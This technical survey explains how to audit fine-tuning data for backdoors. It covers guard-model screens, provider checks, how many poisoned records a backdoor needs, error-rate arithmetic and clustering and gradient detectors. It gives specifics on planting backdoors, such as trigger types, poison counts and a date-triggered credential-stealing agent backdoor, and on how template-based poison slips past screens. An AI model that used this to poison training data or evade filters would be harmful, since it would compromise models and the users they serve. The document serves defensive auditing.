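To test whether length itself caused the drop, the researchers also filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage. The catch rate then fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, meaning that the unsafe passage becomes a smaller part of what the guard reads. In a record of an agent's work, one harmful command among hundreds of file reads is diluted in the same way.

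Cutting the record into pieces brings much of the accuracy back. Chen and colleagues split texts into segments of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each, and flagged the whole text if any segment was unsafe. They chose the segment size by length, and sometimes left the text whole. On their main test, the average F1 of six guards rose from 65 to 82. The method multiplies the chances of a false alarm, however. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, independently of one another. A record of 32,768 words makes 64 segments of 512 words, and the chance that at least one raises an alarm is

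$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%.$$

An auditor who splits records should therefore set a stricter threshold for each segment than for a short record. The auditor should also include the original prompt with each segment, or the short answer about the bath will again be impossible to interpret.

Evidence on code is limited, despite current concern about coding agents. When Chen and colleagues used source code as the filler, the average catch rate of six guards fell from 84% to 49% as the text grew. That test measures whether a guard can find unsafe prose surrounded by code, not whether it can recognise that a function exposes a password. Reflection intends Iris for English conversation and lists agent transcripts with tool calls as future work. For records like those Hubinger and colleagues used, where the unsafe content is an exploitable line of code, a capable general model told to look for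 vulnerabilities is a more natural choice than a guard model, and a conventional security scanner can run alongside it.

Work on languages other than English mostly covers widely spoken ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude's verdicts with a person's on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and found a kappa of 0.86 for whether the response gave harmful help. *Exstill* tested guards in six languages, five of them European. Llama Guard 4 trailed the developer's own model by 13 to 15 F1 points in English, and by more in the other languages. PolyGuardPrompts, a test set used in *HaloGuard 2.0*, contains the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, and an auditor whose data is in a less common language can use it to check the screen. Any drop in accuracy between languages therefore comes from the language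 or the translation.

### What fine-tuning services check

Companies that sell fine-tuning also run a pointwise screen. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check that runs when the customer imports the data and looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the training job fails, and the customer isn't charged and gets a message naming the types of harm. If the data passes, Microsoft trains the model and then holds simulated conversations with it. If the model produces too much harmful content, the customer can't deploy it.

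That description dates from when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models that Microsoft's customers could fine-tune, but both checks appear to have continued. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a guide to Microsoft's platform that the third-party site carried in June 2026, includes a script for customers whose file "has failed data safety check". The script scores each row from 0 to 7 for the same types of harm and can save a copy of the file without the failing rows. In May 2026, Microsoft still required safety evaluations before a customer could deploy a checkpoint from a paused job.

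None of Microsoft's four categories covers exploitable code, fraud or dangerous medical advice. The data check would probably flag a backdoor that made a chatbot abusive, but it might miss one that made a coding assistant write insecure code. The test of the trained model might miss it too, even if a programmer could easily see the problem in every poisoned response.

OpenAI has also rejected training files. According to an error message quoted by a customer in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or was an attempt to create a model that would violate them. The wording suggests an unstated limit on the number or share of bad records. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company also tests the trained model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold,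 and blocks deployment if too many examples in a category fail. The list is broader than Microsoft's and includes propaganda, sensitive data and instructions for illegal acts.

### False alarms on legitimate data

Customers' complaints give some idea of the problems these checks cause honest users. But these are individual reports, and outsiders can't inspect the files to tell whether a rejection was deserved.

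*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a dataset that failed Microsoft's check for violence. The organisation that wanted to train on it was building a classifier and needed the flagged lines. It already had Microsoft's permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but customers can't change the thresholds of the training check. If the dataset followed the usual form for a classifier, the violent text was in the prompts and each response was a short label such as "violent". The model would then have learned to recognise violent text rather than write it. A screen that judged each response in the light of its prompt could have distinguished this dataset from one that trains a model to write violent text.

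*OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes training data that included dialogue from films and television. Cohen removed every conversation that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged, but the file still failed Microsoft's check for violence. The mismatch is less surprising because the two companies use different classifiers and Cohen's script relied on the tool's default verdicts. The script defined a much stricter threshold of 0.001 but never applied it.

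The same thing happened to customers who used OpenAI's tool to prepare files for OpenAI. In *Public Moderation API Passed*, the tool flagged hardly any records, but the company rejected the file. *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that a dataset with no flags, even at a threshold of 0.001, worked for GPT-3.5 but failed for GPT-4.1 and every GPT-4o model. Most likely, the check before training covered more than the public tool does. OpenAI's message refers to its usage policies, which cover much more than the tool's categories, and the company may have held newer models to a stricter standard. Developers therefore can't treat a clean result from the public tool as advance approval.

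In at least one case the provider seems to have been at fault. A customer wrote in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that the same dataset had first produced an acceptable model and later a rejected one. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

Passing the public tool is also weak evidence that a dataset is safe. *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model* describes a case in which every prompt was screened with the tool before training, yet the finished model still sometimes produced violent or discriminatory text. It suggests that the tool may have missed some abusive material. By this account, though, the tool screened only the prompts, and the model learned from the responses. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports both false positives and missed attacks in a single dataset. The tool flagged more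 than a tenth of the ordinary records used to build the dataset, including a passage musing on death, but none of the adversarial records.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service that ran these checks. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027.

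Some customers will move to another provider, which will continue to audit their data. Microsoft invited them to bring their training files to its platform, but gave new customers only until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o there. It also offers several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but it describes safety checks only for OpenAI's models.

Others will train open-weight models on their own machines, where no outside company screens the data and a dishonest developer can skip the audit. An honest developer has to do the whole audit itself. It can use Iris, which Reflection has released under a free licence and which runs on a single data-centre GPU. The developer also controls the policy and the threshold, so an organisation like Ayala's could keep its violent examples and still screen the responses. But it has to build the screen, label a sample to test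 it and decide what to do with the flags, work that a customer of a hosted service could leave partly to the provider.

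## Error rates, record counts and when to reject a dataset

Whether a screen that catches 95% of poisoned records is good enough depends on how many the attacker inserted and how many have to get through for the backdoor to work.

### How many poisoned records a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues ran the most thorough test and found that the number of poisoned records needed to plant a backdoor hardly depends on the size of the dataset. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents never produced a reliable backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. In the largest model's training data, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens.

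Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a dataset auditor's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, harmful requests that contained a trigger and received a harmful answer, and an equal number of matched refusals. They varied the number of poisoned records and the amount of clean data separately, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 records. Attack success rose with the number of poisoned records and barely changed with the amount of clean data. In one run with 100 poisoned records out of 1,000, the model answered 96% of triggered harmful requests and refused all untriggered ones.

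GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, showed the same pattern. In one version the trigger made the model answer in German. Attack success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, where *N* is the size of the dataset and *n* the number of poisoned records:

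$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{\,n}}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned records when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 records. The formula underestimates the number needed, giving just over 30 for 80% success in the smallest dataset, so it is more useful for showing how that number changes with dataset size than for its exact values.

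The developer's training settings matter more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 records, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned records to pass 80% attack success at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The order of the data matters too. When all the poisoned records came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought attack success close to zero. But developers usually shuffle their data, and the attack was most effective when the poisoned records were shuffled in with the clean ones.

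### Why there is no universal safe number

Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautioned that the pretraining result involved a simple, low-stakes behaviour and might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later experiments have confirmed that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the dataset, but the number needed varies widely.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a small agent 161 times to add a command that uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. They counted a run as successful only if the backdoor fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned records succeeded, even when those records made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. A backdoor that steals credentials a third of the time would not count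 as a success, but it would still seriously harm the user. Near the boundary between failure and success, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

In these experiments, a larger clean dataset made the backdoor harder to notice without making it harder to plant. Of the 36 successful models trained on at least as many clean records as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned records than clean ones misfired that rarely. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data even strengthens the poison in some cases, so a developer can't rely on dilution as a defence.

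Agents also proved harder to poison through pretraining. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough to make a model produce gibberish, and the agent ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With about 500,000 documents, it ran the command on 20%. After the poisoning, those agents went through a full course of clean training, which probably weakened the backdoor. Syros and colleagues found that at poison rates of up to 10%, their coding-agent backdoor never worked on tasks unlike those in its training data. If they kept the amount of clean data fixed, the number and share of poisoned records rose together, so we can't tell from this result which mattered.

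At the other extreme, a backdoor triggered by the length of the input reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned records in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). The same model can be easy to poison in one way and hard in another. Of the models Hughes and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B was the most susceptible to losing its refusals, but attempts to make it misclassify text succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time, compared with close to 100% for several other models. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned records fixed, and measured success rates from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned records were used.

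An auditor can therefore treat a few dozen surviving records as dangerous when the backdoored behaviour is simple, such as answering harmful requests, but can't certify any number as safe.

### How many flags are real

Precision is the share of flagged records that really are poisoned. With *n* poisoned records among *N*, a true-positive rate *t* and a false-positive rate *f*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n\,t}{n\,t + (N-n)\,f}.$$

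Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 50 of them poisoned, and a screen has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, the screen flags 47.5 poisoned records and 99.5 of the 9,950 clean ones, so about a third of the 147 flags are correct. At two minutes per flag, one person can check them all in about five hours.

Because the attacker needs roughly the same number of records whatever the size of the dataset, precision falls as the dataset grows:

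| Records in the dataset | Poisoned | Flagged | Share of flags that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 147 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 1,047 | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 10,047 | 0.5% |

For half of the flags in the largest dataset to be correct, the screen must wrongly flag no more than about one clean record in 21,000. The guard models in the *Exstill* comparison flagged 18% to 29% of harmless content. At that rate, they would raise 180,000 to 290,000 false alarms on a million records, which would take three to five years of full-time reading to review. Ordinary recipes and emails would probably cause fewer false alarms, because test sets for guards contain many borderline items.

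A higher catch rate doesn't make up for more false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combines images and text, caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average and flagged 5.4% of clean ones. If those rates carried over to the 10,000-record example, the filter would catch about two more poisoned records than the 95% screen but raise 438 more false alarms, and only 8% of its flags would be correct.

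The auditor also has to measure these rates. If a screen flags none of 300 records known to be clean, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. Measuring the true-positive rate requires records known to be poisoned. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, recommends planting known-malicious samples to check that nobody has sabotaged a filter. The same samples give a rough estimate of the filter's true-positive rate. If the screen catches all of 20 planted records, that rate is probably above 86%, at least for attacks like those the auditor thought to plant. The auditor has to remove the planted records before training.

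### Removing the poison and noticing the attack

If the auditor simply deletes what the screen flags, the average number of poisoned records left is

$$n(1-t).$$

A screen with a 95% true-positive rate misses an average of 2.5 out of 50 poisoned records, which is probably too few to create a backdoor. But if an attacker inserts 1,000 poisoned records, the same screen misses an average of 50.

Noticing that somebody has attacked the dataset is much easier, because it takes only one credible flag. Let *p* be the chance that any given poisoned record leads to such a flag, meaning that the screen flags it, a person reads it, and that person recognises that something is wrong. If the records are independent of one another, the chance of noticing at least one is

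$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* at only 10% and 50 poisoned records, the chance of flagging at least one of them is 99.5%. The screen would miss about 45 of the records, quite possibly enough for a working backdoor, but it would still almost certainly alert the auditor.

This makes even the million-record dataset manageable. The auditor can't read all 10,047 flagged records but can read a random sample of 500. Each flagged poisoned record has about a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is 91%, compared with 2.5% for 500 records drawn at random from the unscreened dataset.

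The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the classifier catches or misses each record independently. If an attacker writes 50 records from one template, they look much the same to a classifier, and if it misses one, it will probably miss the rest. In the extreme case, the 50 records behave like a single record, and the chance of noticing them falls from 99.5% to 10%. With five templates of ten records each, it would be 41%. Templates also make the number of surviving records vary more. If all 50 records share one template, a screen that catches 95% of templates still leaves 2.5 records on average, but it removes all 50 records 95% of the time and none 5% of the time. A second screen helps most if it works differently from the first, such as a model judge alongside a guard model, because the two are less likely to miss the same template.

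At a false-positive rate of 1%, a clean dataset of 10,000 records produces about 100 flags, so a flag by itself is no evidence of an attack. The total number of flags doesn't help much either, because a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can account for the excess. If the rate on this kind of data were 1.5%, a clean dataset would produce 150 flags, more than the 147 in the example. Someone has to read the flagged records, confirm that the responses are unsafe, and look for the same words in other harmful requests, both answered and refused.

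### The filter calculation in *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne argue that filters for pretraining data need extraordinary accuracy, because a backdoor depends on how many poisoned documents survive filtering. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, and assume that 250 surviving documents are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 250,000. At 1,150 tokens each, that is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs only about 29 million tokens.

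The arithmetic is correct, but the document length is too low. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the two totals to 420 million and 42 million. Even the larger one is 0.00042% of the data, so the correction doesn't affect the argument. The bigger uncertainty is whether 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times the size of the largest one tested.

However, the calculation covers only removal. For the attacker to get 250 documents past the 99.9% filter, it would have to catch 249,750 others, any of which could reveal the attack to someone reading the discarded text. Banerjee and Aarne assume for simplicity that the filter never discards clean text, but acknowledge that real filters do. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would also discard about a trillion tokens of good text, and the poison would make up 0.04% of the discarded material.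 A team that read 10,000 discarded documents at random would still have about a 98% chance of finding a poisoned one, if the documents were of similar length and the team recognised it.

Fine-tuning datasets are also small enough to change the result of the removal calculation. For 50 records to survive a filter that catches 99%, the attacker must insert 5,000, which is half of a 10,000-record dataset. At 99.9%, the attacker would need 50,000, more than the dataset holds. The better measurements of guard models are nearer 94%. At that rate the attacker would need about 833 records, but several hundred openly unsafe responses would be hard for a developer to overlook.

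### Deleting records or setting the data aside

An isolated unsafe response that shares no unusual wording or supplier with other flagged records is most likely an annotator's mistake, and deleting it is enough. Several confirmed records with the same odd phrase in the prompt suggest an attacker, and the auditor then has to estimate how many more there are. If the auditor has confirmed *c* poisoned records with a process that finds a share *t* of them, the number still in the data is roughly

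$$\frac{c\,(1-t)}{t}.$$

If a detector finds 95% of the poisoned records and 47 are confirmed, two or three remain in the dataset. If it finds only 10% and 5 are confirmed, about 45 remain, and deleting the 5 would achieve almost nothing.

Once the auditor has worked out the trigger, a search for it will find the records that the screen missed. But the attacker may have used a second trigger or template, and the estimate doesn't cover templates that the screen can't detect. The confirmed records also show that somebody with access to their batch was trying to plant a backdoor, so every other record in it deserves less trust. The safer response is to quarantine everything from that source, keeping it out of training and preserving it for investigation.

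Whether this is worth the cost depends on the chance *q* that a working backdoor would remain after deletion, the harm *H* it would do, and the cost *B* of losing or replacing the batch. Quarantine is the better choice when

$$q\,H > B.$$

If a backdoored model would cost the developer 200 times as much as a new batch, the developer should quarantine the batch when *q* exceeds 0.5%. After a confirmed attack, deletion alone rarely brings *q* below that threshold, because a screen can miss a whole template. When the only finding is a few careless answers from an otherwise reliable supplier, *q* may well be lower, and discarding the batch would waste thousands of good records.

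Fine-tuning services combine rejecting whole files with removing individual records. Microsoft's sample error message for a rejected file reads "fix the data and try again", which in practice means deleting records. The message that Ayala received also gave the line numbers of some of the offending records. In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI said that its service skips some flagged images and blocks the entire file only for outright violations. Customers aren't told which images were skipped. Detailed messages help an honest customer who has bought a bad batch. If the customer is the attacker, though, the corrected file will consist of the records that the check missed. A provider that sees signs of a deliberate backdoor therefore has good reason to hold the customer's uploads for human review instead of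 inviting another attempt.

### Limits on contributors, and records of origin

A developer can also cap the number of records each person supplies, which limits how many poisoned records any one person can insert. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 records comes from 50 annotators, with a limit of 200 records each. One dishonest annotator can then insert at most 200 poisoned records, and a screen that catches 95% of them would leave about 10. With a limit of 1,000 records each, about 50 could remain.

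The limit on what each contributor may supply should be a fixed number of records. A 1% limit would allow 10 records in a dataset of 1,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000, but an attacker needs about the same number in both. The limit should also cover record length, because a long conversation can demonstrate the same behaviour many times. Anthropic makes the equivalent point about pretraining, where an attacker who can get one web page into the data can make the page longer.

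These limits work only if the contributors are separate people. An attacker with several accounts gets several allowances, and a manager at the contracting firm who can edit everyone's work isn't bound by any of them. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning public web pages.

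Knowing who wrote each record also makes an attack easier to detect. If one of the 50 annotators wrote all 50 poisoned records in the example, the screen flags about 49 of that person's 200 records and about 2 from each of the other annotators. The difference is obvious before anyone reads the flagged records. It disappears if each annotator contributed one poisoned record, but then the attacker would have to control all 50 annotators or the system that stores their work.

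Knowing who wrote each record also reduces how much data a developer has to quarantine. Setting aside one annotator's work removes 2% of this dataset, while a developer who can't tell who wrote what may have to set aside all of it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source address and date of web data, the model that generated any synthetic data, and every later change to the records. They also recommend having more than one person approve each change and regularly checking the files' hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters it. A matching hash would show that the manager hadn't changed the delivered file, but not that the file was clean when it arrived. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on how outside suppliers could prove their data is clean, for example with records of everyone who handled it.

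## Comparing records across the dataset

A screen that judges records one at a time can miss fifty poisoned records that an attacker wrote from the same template. Dataset-level checks look for patterns across many records, assuming that poisoned records resemble each other more than clean records do. This is a reasonable assumption because a model learns a trigger only through repetition, and the repeated content makes the records alike. Some checks compare the wording of responses. Others compare a model's internal representations of the records, or the changes that each record would make to the model. The simplest count how often each word begins or ends a prompt.

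### Clustering the responses

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RFTC (Reference-Filtration and Tfidf-Clustering), which compares the words in the responses. It was designed for models that write text. Many older methods rely on how a classifier's probabilities shift between a few classes, which a text generator doesn't have.

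In the first stage, a small reference model writes its own response to every prompt. RFTC splits the dataset's response into sentences and measures the share of each sentence's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the reference response. The record's score is its lowest sentence score, because an attacker may add one bad sentence to a long and otherwise correct answer. In one test record, the prompt asks what an article is about and the response reads "auto races. But I may be lying to you." If the reference model also answers "auto races", the first sentence matches completely, but the second shares no word pairs with the reference response, so the record scores 0. RFTC treats any record that scores below 10% as suspicious.

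The second stage converts each suspicious response into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, by a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A word gets a high number if it is frequent in that response and rare in the others. In the basic version, for a word *w* in a response *d*,

$$\text{tfidf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)},$$

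where tf(*w*, *d*) is the number of times the word occurs in the response, *N* is the number of responses and df(*w*) is the number that contain the word. Among 1,500 suspicious responses, a word that occurs once in half of them gets 0.69 in each, and a word that occurs once in only 50 gets 3.4. If those 50 responses all contain the attacker's sentence, its unusual words produce the same high numbers in each, and the responses lie close together. Ordinary responses each have their own unusual words and lie further apart.

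RFTC then sorts the responses into clusters with k-means, a procedure that assigns each item to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. RFTC tries up to ten clusters and stops where adding another hardly tightens them. It keeps the loosest cluster, whose responses lie furthest from their centre on average, and deletes the others.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested RFTC on two sets of Chinese–English translations and on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Their triggers were rare strings of letters, pairs of interjections, and a particular sentence structure.

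| Dataset | Poisoned records caught | Clean records deleted, poisoned data | Clean records deleted, unpoisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 (translation) | 96.2–97.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| WMT18 (translation) | 99.7–99.8% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| CoQA (questions) | 95.9–98.2% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

Without a defence, the backdoors worked on 80% to 99% of triggered prompts. After RFTC, they never worked.

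The last column matters most to an auditor whose data is probably clean. RFTC keeps only one cluster of suspicious responses and deletes the others even if nobody has poisoned the data, so its deletions are not evidence of an attack. The researchers found that these deletions did little harm to the trained model.

RFTC also did worse in one test with little poison. On a sample of 10,000 translations with a 1% poison rate, it caught only 65.4% of the records with rare-letter triggers. That attack used three triggers, each with its own malicious sentence, so RFTC most likely found two of the three clusters and kept the third with the clean data. Judging by the published scores, that test had about 300 poisoned records, 1% of the sample for each trigger. About 100 therefore stayed in the data, more than enough for a simple backdoor, and they may all have contained the same trigger.

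The first stage makes the clustering workable. Without it, clustering at the 1% rate deleted between 23% and 44% of the clean records, and a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory couldn't process the full IWSLT2017 dataset. When the first stage was included, RFTC needed about 203 billion arithmetic operations per record on the graphics processor, fewer than any of the four methods it was compared with. The reference model can be very small. One with 9 million parameters wrongly marked 17% of clean records as suspicious, compared with 14% for one with 610 million.

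This comparison works unusually well on translations and short factual answers, but two good answers to "How should I prepare for a job interview?" may share hardly any word pairs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers are hard to compare. On ordinary chat data, the first stage could mark most records as suspicious, leaving nearly all the filtering to the clustering stage.

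### Spectral signatures

An older approach compares representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) developed it for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. If a trigger reliably predicts a label, training tends to give it a large effect on the representation, which shifts all the triggered examples in roughly the same direction.

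For each label, the defender takes the representations *R*(*x*ᵢ) of all the examples with that label and subtracts their average. The next step is to find the direction *v*, of length 1, along which the centred representations vary most. The outlier score of each example is its squared projection on that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\right)^2.$$

Suppose five records are each represented by two numbers, and the last record is poisoned. The average representation is (0.6, 0.8). The four clean records spread equally in every direction, so the poisoned one determines the main direction, which is also (0.6, 0.8).

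| Record | Representation | Projection after centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| Clean | (0, 1) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Poisoned | (3, 4) | 4.0 | 16 |

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times the maximum number of examples they expect the attacker to have inserted, because some clean examples may also have high scores.

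They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. One round of deletion removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2%, close to the 1.2% error of a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on the raw pixels failed, so the method depends on what the network has learned.

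Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the two groups separate almost completely. If *ε* is the poisoned share of the data and *σ*² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, it is enough that the squared distance between the group averages is at least

$$\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11*σ* apart when 5% of the records are poisoned, and about 35*σ* apart when 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) are. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the guarantee covers fewer cases as a dataset grows if the number of poisoned records stays the same.

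Variation in clean data can also hide the poisoned direction. If the first two clean records in the example move to (8, −6) and (−8, 6), the main direction becomes almost exactly the line between them. Those two records now score about 100 each, and the poisoned record scores almost 0. A fine-tuning dataset that mixes poetry with tax advice could easily have a main direction like this. Tran and colleagues reduced the variation by examining one class at a time, but an auditor can't do that with response text because it has no fixed labels. Researchers still adapt the method to new kinds of data, including program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

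*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced a related method. It takes the activations of a trained network's last hidden layer, reduces them to fewer dimensions and divides each class into two clusters with k-means. The method relies on the network giving poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. But k-means finds two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender needs another rule to decide whether the split indicates poisoning.

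Both methods can delete a lot of clean data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested them on an attack that changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels but none of the images. To catch 90% of the changed labels in an attack on trucks and deer, spectral signatures had to delete 11,145 clean images and activation clustering 8,630. In an attack on dogs and cats, spectral signatures caught only 76% even after deleting half of every class. The network had learned from the false labels, so its representations of the mislabelled images had moved towards the classes those labels named.

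Dey and Islam then compared each image with the average of its assigned class, using representations from a public model that hadn't been trained on those labels. This check reached 90% on trucks and deer but wrongly flagged 69 clean images. These representations didn't help activation clustering, because that method doesn't check whether a label fits its image and needs a network that has learned the attacker's pattern.

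Their results are also a reason not to choose a method by its detection score. On images of dogs and cats, another method was slightly better at ranking poisoned images above clean ones across the whole dataset, but the model trained on the images it kept had an attack success rate of 67%, compared with 26% for their check. The rate was higher because an auditor deletes only from the top of the ranking, where the other method had put fewer poisoned images.

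### Grouping records by their gradients

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes GraCeFul, a method that compares records by how they would change the model, without a trial training run. It calculates a separate gradient for each record, using the model that the developer plans to fine-tune. The gradient shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss on that record. Two records that push the model towards the same behaviour should have similar gradients, even if their prompts have little in common.

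GraCeFul uses only the gradient of the output layer, the layer that turns the model's internal numbers into scores for the next token. For Llama-2-7B, that is still a grid of about 131 million numbers per record. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation that JPEG compression uses on images, to rewrite the grid as a sum of slow and fast waves. It uses this form because earlier work had found that, viewed this way, models learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks. To save computation, it keeps only the 1/64 of the transformed grid that describes the slowest waves, where most of the signal is. It then compresses the result to 32 numbers, divides the records into two clusters and deletes the smaller one.

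Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the records were poisoned. The poisoned responses gave the normal answer and then added a sentence with a malicious link.

| Dataset | Poisoned records caught | Attack success without a defence | Attack success after GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 87–89% | 82–99% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 95–99% | 0% |
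| NQ | 98–100% | 96–98% | 0% |
| CoQA | 99.6–100% | 96–98% | 0% |

Judging by the published scores, GraCeFul deleted almost no clean records. CUBE, which clusters the model's internal states, caught every poisoned record, but between 46% and 86% of the records it deleted were clean. On CoQA, GraCeFul took 40 minutes before a training run of about four hours, while CUBE took 114 minutes. GraCeFul needs access to the model's parameters, so a customer of a closed fine-tuning service can't run it. Its results also depend on which layer the gradients come from. With gradients from the first attention layer, the backdoors still worked on 60% to 99% of triggered prompts.

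Chen, Zhang and colleagues got much less consistent results when they compared GraCeFul with RFTC. On CoQA, GraCeFul caught every record with a rare-letter trigger but also deleted 20% of the clean data. On IWSLT2017, it caught only 49% of the records with that trigger. They attribute this to GraCeFul's assumption that there is only one trigger. The rare-letter and interjection attacks each used three malicious sentences, which can form three groups, but GraCeFul always divides the data into two. The sentence-structure attack used only one malicious sentence, and GraCeFul caught at least 97.6% of the records with that trigger on every dataset.

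These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, but the lower poison rates in their tests are closer to what an auditor should expect. An attacker who needs 50 poisoned records in a dataset of 10,000 has no reason to insert 1,000 (a 10% rate). When so few records are poisoned, the largest division in the gradients may well be between two kinds of clean record rather than between clean and poisoned ones. *GradSentry* (2026), a newer gradient-based filter, still treats GraCeFul as the best existing method for clustering records.

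### Shared openings, endings and answers

Some structural patterns can be found without a model. One search groups identical responses, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and lists short responses shared by many unrelated prompts. Another counts how often words appear among the first or last few words of a prompt. If 50 prompts about cooking, locks and car repair all end in the same unusual word, that word will rank near the top.

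Tan and colleagues propose both searches for backdoors whose responses look harmless. Their poisoned records would probably have shown up in either, since each prompt ended with the trigger and every response was the same single word. But they didn't run the searches, and there seem to be no published error rates for either in this form. False alarms are certain, because thousands of questions have "Yes" as a good answer, and a developer's template may end every prompt with the same instruction. So the response search has to account for how varied the prompts are, and the prompt search has to check whether the shared ending goes with one kind of response.

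The closest measurement is a word count that ignores position. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024), the researchers inserted a trigger word into 5% of the positive film reviews in a dataset and left the labels correct. For every word, they then calculated

$$\log\frac{P(w \mid \text{positive})}{P(w \mid \text{negative})},$$

a close relative of the lift. The trigger "Seriously" came first with 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34. That gap is small enough that a second test is useful. Raghuram and colleagues inserted the leading candidates into negative reviews and checked whether the fine-tuned model now called them positive. "Seriously" changed far more verdicts than any other word, but this step requires a trained model.

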